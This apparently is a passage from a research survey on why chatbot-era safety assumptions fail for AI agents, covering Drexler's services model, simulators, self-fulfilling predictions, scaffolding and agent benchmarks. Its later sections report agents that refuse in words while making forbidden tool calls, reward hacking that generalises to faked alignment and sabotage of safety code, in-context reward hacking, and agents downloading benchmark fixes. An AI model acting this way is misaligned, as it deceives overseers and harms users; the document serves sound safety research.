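The economic argument has held up well, as the market for agents like Codex shows. It doesn't depend on models being stateless or lacking goals, and it implies that developers will give up either property when doing so is profitable. Gwern also found a weakness in Karnofsky's own example. Drivers routinely follow Google Maps, and directions that are best for each driver can make traffic worse for everyone. The directions still do nothing by themselves, because a person has to turn the wheel, but a person who nearly always follows them provides little protection.

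### Services with bounded tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to take the form of comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each perform tasks, including developing new services. He disputed the idea that it would naturally take the form of one powerful agent. Some of the systems might be agents, but they would be products of the collection, and progress would not depend on them.

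His clearest example is machine translation. A translation system learns from an enormous range of text, and perfect translation would require knowledge of sport, chemistry and human motives. The system is still a function from a string to a string, and making it more intelligent does not extend its task beyond translating the sentence.

According to a well-known argument, nearly any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Drexler points out that the argument applies to goals that concern the future. For a task with a narrow scope and a near end, acquiring resources wastes effort, and developers who train for efficiency will tend to remove that behavior. A system with a bounded goal can therefore be safe in this respect, whether or not it keeps records. Drexler leaves open how many tasks are as neatly bounded as translation, and some, such as running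 a company, plainly are not.

Statelessness matters to Drexler's argument when people use several untrusted oracles to check one another. Collusion is harder among many different systems that each make one decision, mostly unobserved, than among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see each other's actions. Drexler recommends using different systems to propose answers and to criticize them, and applying fixed copies without memory to each problem. Ten copies of one language model meet his memory condition but not his diversity condition, because they share all their weights and are likely to make the same mistakes.

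He also offers an answer to the worry about manipulative advice. Let $m$ be the advice, $A$ the event that the client follows it, and $V$ the value of the result, which is zero if the client ignores it. An adviser that optimizes for results maximizes

$$P(A \mid m)\ \mathbb{E}[V \mid m, A]$$

and can raise this by making the advice more persuasive. Drexler would have it maximize only the second factor. Suppose an honest plan is worth 10 and half of clients follow it, while an exaggerated pitch for a worse plan is worth 8 and 90% follow it. The first rule prefers the pitch, by 7.2 to 5, and Drexler's rule prefers the honest plan, by 10 to 8.

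The repair works only if the wording of the advice doesn't affect which clients follow it. A health service that scores itself only on patients who comply could make its advice so demanding that only the fittest follow it, and its average would rise without any patient being better off. Designers would have to estimate the effect of following the advice on the same group of clients, regardless of how many accept it. Drexler expected trouble from the market, where the most popular adviser may be the most seductive.

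He partly disagrees with Gwern about competition. He accepts that the need for speed will push people to hand over tactical decisions, such as missile guidance and financial trading. But he argues that people have time to make strategic decisions by choosing from a menu of excellent options, so they lose little by keeping control. Programming agents fall in between. Users don't want to approve every command, but they can still set the task and review the finished code.

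Drexler later adapted the services model to language models. In his "role architecture", a developer divides a large task into roles such as proposing plans, criticizing them and carrying them out, and people make the important choices. A model can fill each role in a separate episode that starts afresh. Drexler treats limits on goals and limits on memory as separate safeguards. He says the first can fail if a prompt draws out a power-seeking character that the model learned from fiction, and the second can fail if a developer adds long-term memory. Where a task needs memory, he wants people to be able to read and audit it. One reader remarked that a single programmer can connect model calls with a short script, and that most of the resulting system's agency comes from the script.

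### Simulators and predictors

Older writing on AI safety sorted advanced systems into agents, genies and oracles. As Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* summarizes them, an agent pursues a goal without further orders, a genie carries out an order and waits for the next, and an oracle answers a question and waits. In *Simulators* (2022), Janus argued that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, is none of these.

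Janus compares a language model to a law of physics, which governs people and rocks alike, regardless of what the people want. The model likewise applies one rule, $p_\theta(w_i \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$, to whatever text it receives. If that text is a story about a swindler, the likely continuation contains more swindling. Janus calls the model a simulator and the swindler a simulacrum. The model as a whole does not seem to pursue anything, but a prompt can make its output goal-directed.

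So the text can contain goals even if the rule that generates it has none. Statelessness doesn't prevent this, because the character's plans are in the transcript, and a scaffold that returns the transcript with each call lets the model continue the character. Janus adds the condition that training must have produced a predictor, which nobody can establish from the training objective alone.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) turned this view into a plan for using powerful models safely. It describes a language model as predicting the output of a "camera", meaning the whole process that collects and filters text from the internet. A prompt is an observation, and the model continues it as the text would probably continue in a world where that observation occurred. The plan is for developers to choose observations whose most likely source is a careful human,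 such as a researcher who has had a year to work on a problem.

The plan runs into trouble when developers ask for too much. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was probably the work of exceptional humans, but in 2022 it was almost certainly the work of a computer. The same inference applies to research. Suppose a model gives a 1% prior probability to an AI author, and suppose an AI would produce a result this good 10% of the time and a human 0.01% of the time. Given the result, the probability of an AI author is

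$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.91$$

The model then predicts what an AI would write, and that AI might be hostile. This can happen even if no hostile AI exists, because the model only has to represent the possibility of one. Hubinger and colleagues advise developers to request only text that the model is capable of producing and that some group of humans could plausibly have written.

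Their plan requires the model to have a myopic goal, meaning that it makes each output the best available prediction and never picks an early output to make later predictions easier. Statelessness does not ensure this, because a stateless model could still give an answer now that leads people to ask easier questions later. Hubinger and colleagues consider the danger greater when software feeds a model's output back into it, as an agent's scaffold does at every step. They also describe a failure in which a model infers that it wrote the text it is reading and may then try to predict its own next output, which makes any output a correct prediction.

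They were unsure whether the predictor view still fits models after further training on human ratings. It is even less certain to fit agents trained by rewarding success over many steps, because that training selects outputs for their consequences.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor can cause harm without any tools if people act on its predictions. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a model predicts that the stock market will fall, its users sell their shares, and the market falls. Even an investor who knows that the forecast caused the fall is better off selling. Human forecasters have the same problem. Levmore (2026) notes in *Capital Markets and Oracles* that it is often hard to know whether a warning will fulfil or defeat itself. For example, a teacher who predicts that a student will fail may discourage the student or prompt them to study.

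Abram Demski illustrated the problem in 2019 with a parable about a prediction machine called the Predict-O-Matic. One proposed remedy was to build the machine so that it would not recognize itself in its model of the world. John_Maxwell pointed out in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) that the model might still contain an object called the Predict-O-Matic that seems to make accurate predictions.

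Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, explains how the machine can arrive at a self-fulfilling prophecy without identifying itself as the object it is reasoning about. The machine drafts a forecast $X$ and predicts that publishing it would lead to $X'$. That contradicts the rule that the Predict-O-Matic is always right, so the machine changes the forecast to $X'$, which would lead to $X''$, and so on until it reaches a forecast that would come true if published.

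A forecast that comes true when published is a fixed point, and there may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. If it announces probability $r$, depositors react and the true probability becomes

$$f(r) = r - \tfrac{3}{2}(r - 0.1)(r - 0.6)(r - 0.9)$$

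The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Maxwell's procedure reaches one of them, depending on the first draft. A first draft of 50% would produce a true probability of 47.6%, and further revisions bring the forecast down to 10%. A first draft of 70% would produce 71.8%, and the revisions end at 90%. The procedure therefore determines whether the bank is likely to survive or fail, although nobody chose between those outcomes.

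Rewarding accuracy can make this worse. A proper scoring rule is a way of grading forecasts so that honesty earns the highest expected score, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. One such rule gives a forecast $r$ of an event with true probability $q$ an expected score of

$$2\left[rq + (1-r)(1-q)\right] - r^2 - (1-r)^2$$

In the bank example, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% both score 0.82, and 60% scores 0.52. The AI gets the highest score, 0.892, by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the true probability to 94.6%. This forecast exaggerates the risk and nearly guarantees the failure of a bank that could have had a 90% chance of avoiding a run.

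Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this conflict is typical. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast does not score best, and under fairly mild conditions the honest and best-scoring forecasts almost never coincide. When there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, designers can choose a rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. No rule can guarantee this when there are three or more outcomes.

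Language models are trained with a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, on text that already exists, so their predictions can't change that text. Hubinger and colleagues observe that this training therefore gives a model no incentive either to exploit its influence on the world or to ignore it. What the model does when people ask about the future depends on how the training happens to generalize. They worry most about a model that does use its influence, because it might steer toward stable worlds that are easier to predict, including ones in which people are dead.

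Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies. Developers could ask for a prediction about a world in which nobody reads the output, as with the counterfactual oracle, but other AI systems in that world might anticipate the output and act on it. Developers could ask only about the past, but a model might still use its own existence as evidence about how events turned out. Or they could try to train a model that ignores all effects of its predictions, although nobody has a full list of those effects. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world probably must not contain any powerful AI, which rules out most questions about the real future.

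Statelessness doesn't prevent this, because the depositors remember the forecast even if the model keeps no record of it. A lack of wider goals doesn't prevent it either, since the problem also arises with Maxwell's machine, which only searches for a consistent forecast, and with the newspaper's AI, which only optimizes its score.

### Six assumptions

The design of chatbots, more than this literature, encouraged two further beliefs. One is the trusted-input assumption, that everything the model reads as an instruction comes from its user or developer. This is natural in a plain chat, where the developer writes the standing instructions and the user types the rest, although the user can paste in text written by someone else.

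The test-transfer assumption is that testing the model's replies tells you how the deployed system will behave. If a product only makes separate calls to the model and displays the results, a large sample of replies is also a sample of the product's behaviour. Karnofsky came close to this assumption when he proposed using a tool to test the goals people meant to give an agent later. In an online debate about language models, one participant predicted that large companies would keep their systems stateless because stateless software is easier to test. The other found this mostly persuasive, but thought customers might want assistants that remember them.

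| Assumption | Who stated it or relied on it | How it followed informally from the picture | Addition that strains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert output | Karnofsky, for tools. Most writers on boxing accepted it but denied that it made an oracle safe. | A reply is only text on a screen. | Tools that carry out the output |
| Trusted input | None of these authors | Only the developer and the user write to the model. | Tools that fetch strangers' text |
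| Reset | Drexler, as one safeguard against collusion, and Ord, for his yes-or-no oracle | Each new chat starts from nothing. | Memory |
| Independence | Bostrom's comparison of several oracles needs something like it. Drexler wanted to secure it through diversity. | One chat cannot reach another. | Shared memory and network services |
| Test transfer | Karnofsky, in a limited form | A sample of replies is a sample of behaviour. | The loop |
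| Closed boundary | Armstrong and O'Rorke, and Cohen and colleagues, as a condition of their designs. Karnofsky limited a tool to fixed data and a few safe requests. | Text goes in and text comes out. | Code execution and network access |

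## What a loop around the model can compute that a single call cannot

The simplest addition to a stateless text function is a loop that feeds its output back in. This can extend what the system computes even if the function itself never changes. A child who can only add one to a number can still add 7 and 5 by adding one to 7 five times, keeping count to know when to stop. In an agent, the fixed weights perform the repeated step, and the context and the environment store the record of progress.

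Suppose a ball is under the second of five cups, and someone swaps cups 2 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 4 and 5. The ball moves to cup 4, stays there, then moves to cup 5. Each update needs only the current position and the next swap. It is much harder to read a list of ten thousand swaps and immediately name the ball's final position, without noting any position along the way.

### Answering at once and answering in steps

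Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens in parallel, so a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. The corresponding class in complexity theory is TC⁰, the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Earlier proofs showed that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Most theorists believe that following the ball through any number of swaps is not in TC⁰.

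Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked what changes when the model may write intermediate tokens before answering. Let $n$ be the length of the input, $t(n)$ the number of intermediate tokens, and $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many. They compare this with the time a Turing machine needs. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a finite table of rules and a tape on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. Their result is

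$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}\big(t(n)^2 + n^2\big)$$

On the left, anything a Turing machine can do in $t(n)$ steps, some transformer can do with about as many intermediate tokens. On the right, such a transformer can do no more than a Turing machine could in roughly $t(n)^2 + n^2$ steps, where the tilde means ignoring logarithmic factors. What this implies depends on how $t(n)$ grows:

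- With a number of tokens proportional to $\log n$, the model gains little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where so few would help.
- With a number proportional to $n$, it can follow the ball, by writing one position per swap. It can also simulate every other finite automaton, meaning a machine with a fixed number of states and no other storage.
- With any polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

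For the left-hand side, they construct a transformer that writes one token per step of the Turing machine. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Nothing stores the tape as a whole. To read the current cell, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get the present position, finds the latest earlier step at that position, and looks up the symbol from that step. This requires an exact test of whether two positions $q$ and $k$ are equal. The construction turns each into a vector, and the similarity of the two vectors is

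$$\frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}}$$

which is 1 only when $q = k$. For 3 and 2 it is about 0.99, but for 1,000 and 1,001 it differs from 1 only in the thirteenth decimal place. The theorem therefore lets numerical precision grow with the length of the text, which real models don't do. It also assumes an idealized form of attention and a slightly generalized version of a standard normalization step.

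The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, it doesn't show that training finds them. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P either, and Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) still list this as an open problem in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. If the two classes were equal, intermediate steps would not, in principle, add this kind of computational power.

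The limit also applies to a single model that must handle inputs of every length. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, getting through 1,000 swaps in ten rounds. A model with dozens of layers might therefore handle any list people would actually give it, if training had produced that method.

A model generates its reply one token at a time, so a single call with room to reason already contains a loop of this sort, but the context window limits how long the loop can run. One of Merrill and Sabharwal's examples is deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. Their method needs about $n^2$ steps for an input of $n$ tokens, so an input of 10,000 tokens takes about 100 million steps, 100 times as many as a million-token window can hold.

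### Memory outside the window

A scaffold can work around the context window's limit by storing text elsewhere and supplying only what the next call needs. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proved how much this adds in principle. A deterministic model with a maximum input length is equivalent to a finite automaton, so there are computations it cannot perform. Schuurmans connected such a model to a memory that holds named pieces of text. In each cycle, a short program fetches the next prompt from memory, fills in stored values, calls the model, and saves the assignments it finds in the output, including one that selects the next prompt.

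The short program must not supply the computing power itself, so Schuurmans restricted it to matching and replacing patterns in text and adjusting a counter. The system had to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. The machine he chose has 15 states and two symbols. A typical rule is that in state A, on reading 0, it writes 0, moves right and enters state B. The full set of rules requires only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all of them on Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, at temperature zero, and every output was correct. Each cycle of any computation uses one of these 29 prompts, so the whole computation is correct however long it runs.

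The proof needs unlimited memory and a model that always gives the same output for the same prompt. Hosted models may not meet the second condition, since their output can vary even at temperature zero. Schuurmans also called the behaviour brittle. Some models failed, and the prompts had to avoid "if-then-else" instructions because the model handled them unreliably.

A person wrote the program, and a printed table with 29 rows could have replaced the model, so the result is not evidence that the model can devise an algorithm or carry one out efficiently. It does show that we can't infer the system's limits from the model's, because a few lines of ordinary software and a memory are enough to remove the model's limits. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) also does without the separate memory. It lets the model's output grow without limit and uses that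 text as a queue, which takes 2,027 rules.

### A million moves without an error

A loop that can run forever is useful only if errors don't ruin the result. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is a good test of this. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, but failed almost completely with more.

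Meyerson and colleagues ran a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, on the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and returned one move and the new arrangement. The scaffold passed the move and the new arrangement to the next call and discarded the rest of the output. For each move, the scaffold repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

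Let $p$ be the probability that one vote is right, $k$ the required lead and $s$ the number of moves. If there is only one competing wrong answer, the probability of getting through the whole puzzle is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

If the model gets each move right with probability $p = 0.999$ and there is no voting, the system should make about a thousand mistakes in a million moves. With a required lead of three votes, the chance of even one mistake is about 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

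The formula assumes that errors in the votes are independent, but on a few moves the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. One of these moves took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because such replies tended to come from confused reasoning.

The model was given the strategy, and a short conventional program would solve the puzzle with almost no computation. The experiment shows that a loop can make a weak model extremely reliable at carrying out a known procedure, provided that each step is small and has one right answer, but few tasks meet that condition. The method also passes only the current state to each call. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, notes that discarding the history keeps old mistakes in the text from accumulating. But if a wrong arrangement wins the vote,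 every later call starts from it and has no record that could reveal the error.

### What the early scaffolds added

The experimental results are less clear-cut than the theory. In 2022, Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a prompt format in which the model alternates between writing a thought and requesting an action, and the scaffold appends the result. They tested it in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, where the model completed 71% of the tasks with its best prompt, compared with 45% when it wrote actions but no thoughts.

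AutoGPT and BabyAGI made such loops famous in 2023. *Scaffolded LLMs*, a post from that year, describes them as chains of model calls joined to outside facilities, such as a memory that holds a task list. It repeats a story from the tax lawyer Dan Neidle, who asked AutoGPT to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes. AutoGPT found them and then tried to report them to the British tax authority. According to AISafety.info's introduction to scaffolding, this kind of software did not improve fast enough to lead to human-level AI by itself, as some people had expected it might, and a simple scaffold captures most of the benefit for most uses.

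In 2023, Davidson and colleagues tried to put gains of this sort on a common scale by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than five times as much, and some to more than twenty. The survey covered prompting, tools and light additional training as well as loops, so these estimates do not measure scaffolding alone.

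SWE-agent, which Yang and colleagues released in 2024, better isolates the scaffold's effect. It gives the model commands for viewing, searching and editing files that suit a language model better than an ordinary command line does. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18% with these commands and 11% with the ordinary command line.

### Do recent models need more than a thin scaffold?

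Later models seem to depend less on such help. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for GPT-4o that range from 23.2% with SWE-agent to 38.8% with Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, which is about a hundred lines of code, and 77.6% with the much larger OpenHands.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters at least as much as the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, six leading models in one standard scaffold scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's product. Zhang and colleagues say they would be refuted if an experiment that systematically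 varied models and scaffolds found that the models accounted for more of the variation.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran something close to that experiment. They tested seven models in three scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and also reran unchanged combinations, which most earlier comparisons had not done. On 45 hard bug-fixing tasks, rerunning the same combination changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, even though Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call and mini-SWE-agent sends 800.

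This is the best evidence for thin scaffolds, and it undermines many of the single-run gaps cited against them. It doesn't quite refute Zhang and colleagues, whose claim is about models of similar ability, because the seven models differ widely. Liu and Han also found large effects in particular pairings. With one Qwen model, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other scaffolds, apparently because it did not ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent.

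Other comparisons from 2026 are similarly mixed:

- In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office-style tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex. GLM-5.1 varied by less than one point across four scaffolds.
- *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) ran three models on AI research tasks. The best of three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.
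- *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-4o's average score on 15 customer-service tasks fell from 0.667 to 0.400 with a change of scaffold. The ReAct format was the worst for all three models tested. But rerunning one unchanged combination moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks.

Scaffolds affect cost more consistently than they affect success. In Liu and Han's study, the most expensive scaffold for one model cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in success. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

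For bug fixing with a strong model, then, the thin-scaffold view is mostly right. But these experiments all compare one loop with another, and none measures what a model could do with a single call. Even mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and often calls it more than a hundred times per task. If a hundred lines of scaffold code are enough, almost anyone with access to a strong model can turn it into a capable agent, and so can an agent that can edit its own scaffold.

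### The Remote Labor Index

Paid work is a broader test than fixing bugs. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 completed freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

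In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects, or six. Mazeika and colleagues tried GPT-5 in two scaffolds, and it scored 1.7% with a command line and 0.8% with a graphical desktop. The first score is about twice the second, but the difference is only about two projects.

By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, from Claude Fable 5, followed by 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the testers had also improved the scaffold, which now included a second agent acting as a demanding client. This agent opened the finished files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more, and $50 for the others. These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced that November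 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), at a lower price per token than its predecessor.

The best score rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026, but over that period the models and scaffolds improved and the budgets grew. In the July round, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8, which suggests that the model matters a great deal, although Fable 5 also had the higher spending limit. Separating the causes would require running a model from October 2025 in the newer scaffold with the newer budget. The Center for AI Safety, which helps run the index, credits the reviewing agent with turning extra money into better work. That agent has limits too, since AI judges in the same round rated GPT-5.5's work almost three times as high as human judges did.

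### What a capability score belongs to

A capability test measures a combination. Write $S(M, H, B)$ for the score of model $M$ in scaffold $H$ with budget $B$, where the budget covers money, time, tokens and attempts. A developer who tests for dangerous abilities needs to know the highest score that anyone could reach with the model:

$$\max_{H,\,B}\ S(M, H, B)$$

taken over the scaffolds that other people could build and the budgets they could afford. Each test gives one value of $S$, and apart from chance variation the maximum can't be lower. A high score is therefore good evidence of an ability, while a low one may only reflect a poor scaffold or a small budget. AISafety.info draws the practical conclusion that testers should put real effort into scaffolding, because users certainly will after release.

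The number of attempts allowed can change a test's verdict even when the model and scaffold stay the same. Suppose an agent succeeds at some attack in 5% of attempts. If someone can make 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%.

What an agent does also depends on what its tools can reach. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts they downloaded the published fix for the bug they were supposed to repair. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. That was the right decision for measuring programming skill, but a forecast of what the same agents would do on an ordinary connected computer would have to include the downloads.

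## Why safety tests on single replies do not carry over to agents

The assumption that results from safety tests on single replies carry over to deployment was roughly true of a plain chatbot, but an agent applies the same function to different inputs. Testers sampled from $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ for prompts $x$ that they had chosen, while an agent samples from $p_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t)$, where the context $c_t$ holds tool descriptions, web pages and a record of the agent's earlier actions. An agent may also produce hundreds of outputs in a single task.

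Most direct comparisons of the two settings look at refusals, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests and refusals are easy to count.

### The same request to a chatbot and to an agent

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 harmful tasks in eleven categories, such as fraud and harassment, and variations that bring the total to 440. Each task requires two to eight tools. The tools are simulated, so the email tool returns a confirmation without sending anything. For 76 of the tasks, the benchmark also includes a similar request that a model could answer in one chat reply. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests but 50.0% of the agent tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 95.5% and 88.6%, and two older Claude models had gaps of about the same size.

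Every percentage in that comparison equals a whole number out of 44, so the comparison probably used 44 prompts rather than 76. If so, the gap is ten tasks for GPT-4o and three for each Claude model. The gap is in the same direction for all four models, but it is large only for GPT-4o.

A second study from the same month found a much wider gap. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) collected 100 harmful behaviours and wrote each one both as a chat request and as a task for an agent that operates a web browser. They built 40 imitation websites for 77 of the tasks and watched the agents during the other 23, which needed real sites. GPT-4o attempted 12 of the behaviours as a chatbot and 74 as a browser agent, even though the agent tasks used no special wording to get around its training. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 showed the smallest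 drop in safety, attempting 11 and 10 behaviours as agents.

One possible cause of the gap is that an agent's context is much longer than a typical chat prompt. Kumar and colleagues tested this by putting a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens in front of each chat request. Only Gemini 1.5 attempted more of the harmful behaviours, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. In some logs, an agent also wrote that it could not help and then carried on with the task. In one, o1-preview refused several times to answer the security question on another person's account, then clicked on the question to see whether it could choose a different one.

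Later work with other agents had similar results. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a web agent did not refuse 46.6% of a set of malicious tasks, although the model on its own refused all of them.

### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

In a chat, the model's words are its whole output, but an agent can refuse in words and still take the forbidden action. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often agents do this. They gave six leading models imitation tools in six regulated fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals, and analysed 17,420 runs. For each run, they recorded whether the model requested a forbidden tool call and whether its final message was a refusal.

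In about 4,500 runs with safety instructions, the models refused in words and also made a forbidden call in 219. As a share of each model's refusals, this ranged from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. Under instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and had made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. This higher figure is weaker evidence, because those instructions told the model always to call the relevant tools before responding, so a call followed by a refusal is close to following them.

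Some of these cases may be less damning than they look. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the message after the last tool call, so a model that opened a file, read it and then declined to share its contents would count as one of them. A hospital, for example, would still want to know that the agent had opened the file.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, went back to comparing separate runs. Their 2,304 prompts include 384 harmful requests, each in a chat version and two versions with tools. Their main measure ignores requests that the model was willing to help with in chat:

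$$P(\text{unsafe tool call} \mid \text{the model refused the matching chat request})$$

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused 289 of the 384 requests in chat, but made an unsafe call on 150 of those when it had tools. The table gives the results for ordinary tool prompts, without added pressure. The last column covers only runs where the developer's instructions included explicit safety reminders.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | The same, with safety reminders |
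|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, so comparing their chat refusals would not have shown that Qwen's failed to carry over to agents more than twice as often as Llama's.

The lowest figures also need careful reading, because a model can score low by rarely calling tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Cartagena and Teixeira found something similar in larger models. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. Claude's advantage came mostly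 from not calling tools, which would help less in a job that requires them.

Gupta and colleagues also compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless chat prompts, and took the average difference as a signal associated with refusal. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when tools were present, and in all five a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. But restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. In the fifth, Gemma, it prevented 90%, almost entirely by stopping the model from calling any tool. So part of what produces a refusal in chat seems to weaken in the agent setting, but other factors also contribute to the unsafe calls.

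These are small or older models, and no software executed their tool calls. Unlike the chat prompts, the prompts with tools also named specific tools, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having tools from that of the wording.

### Safety training that worked only in chat

The refusal studies compare finished models, whose training is mostly secret. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers controlled the training. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program pass its tests without making it work.

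The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and feigning agreement with its developers' aims. In one test, it worked as an agent on code for AI safety research and tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

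The model then went through ordinary safety training, where it was rewarded for good replies to chat-like prompts. Afterwards, it looked aligned on chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted on agentic tasks. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had fixed the model.

The researchers supplied the knowledge of cheating and chose tasks that allowed it, so the 12% doesn't estimate how often commercial models commit sabotage. But the experiment compared the same model in chat and as an agent, and chat-style training improved the chat results while leaving much of the agent's misconduct in place. This is a direct counterexample to the assumption that safety tests on single replies carry over to agents.

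### When outputs change the next input

In all these experiments, a tester could, with enough effort, write down the agent's input and test the model on it. This is harder when the input depends on what the model did earlier. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), by Pan, Jones and colleagues, studied agents whose outputs change the world and therefore what they read next.

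In one experiment, an agent wrote a post for Twitter and then revised it over several rounds, each time trying to make the previous version more engaging. The posts became more engaging according to an automatic judge, but also more toxic according to a separate scoring tool, although nobody had asked for toxicity. If every revision raised a harm score by 10%, ten revisions would multiply it by about 2.6, and a test of only the first post would miss the increase.

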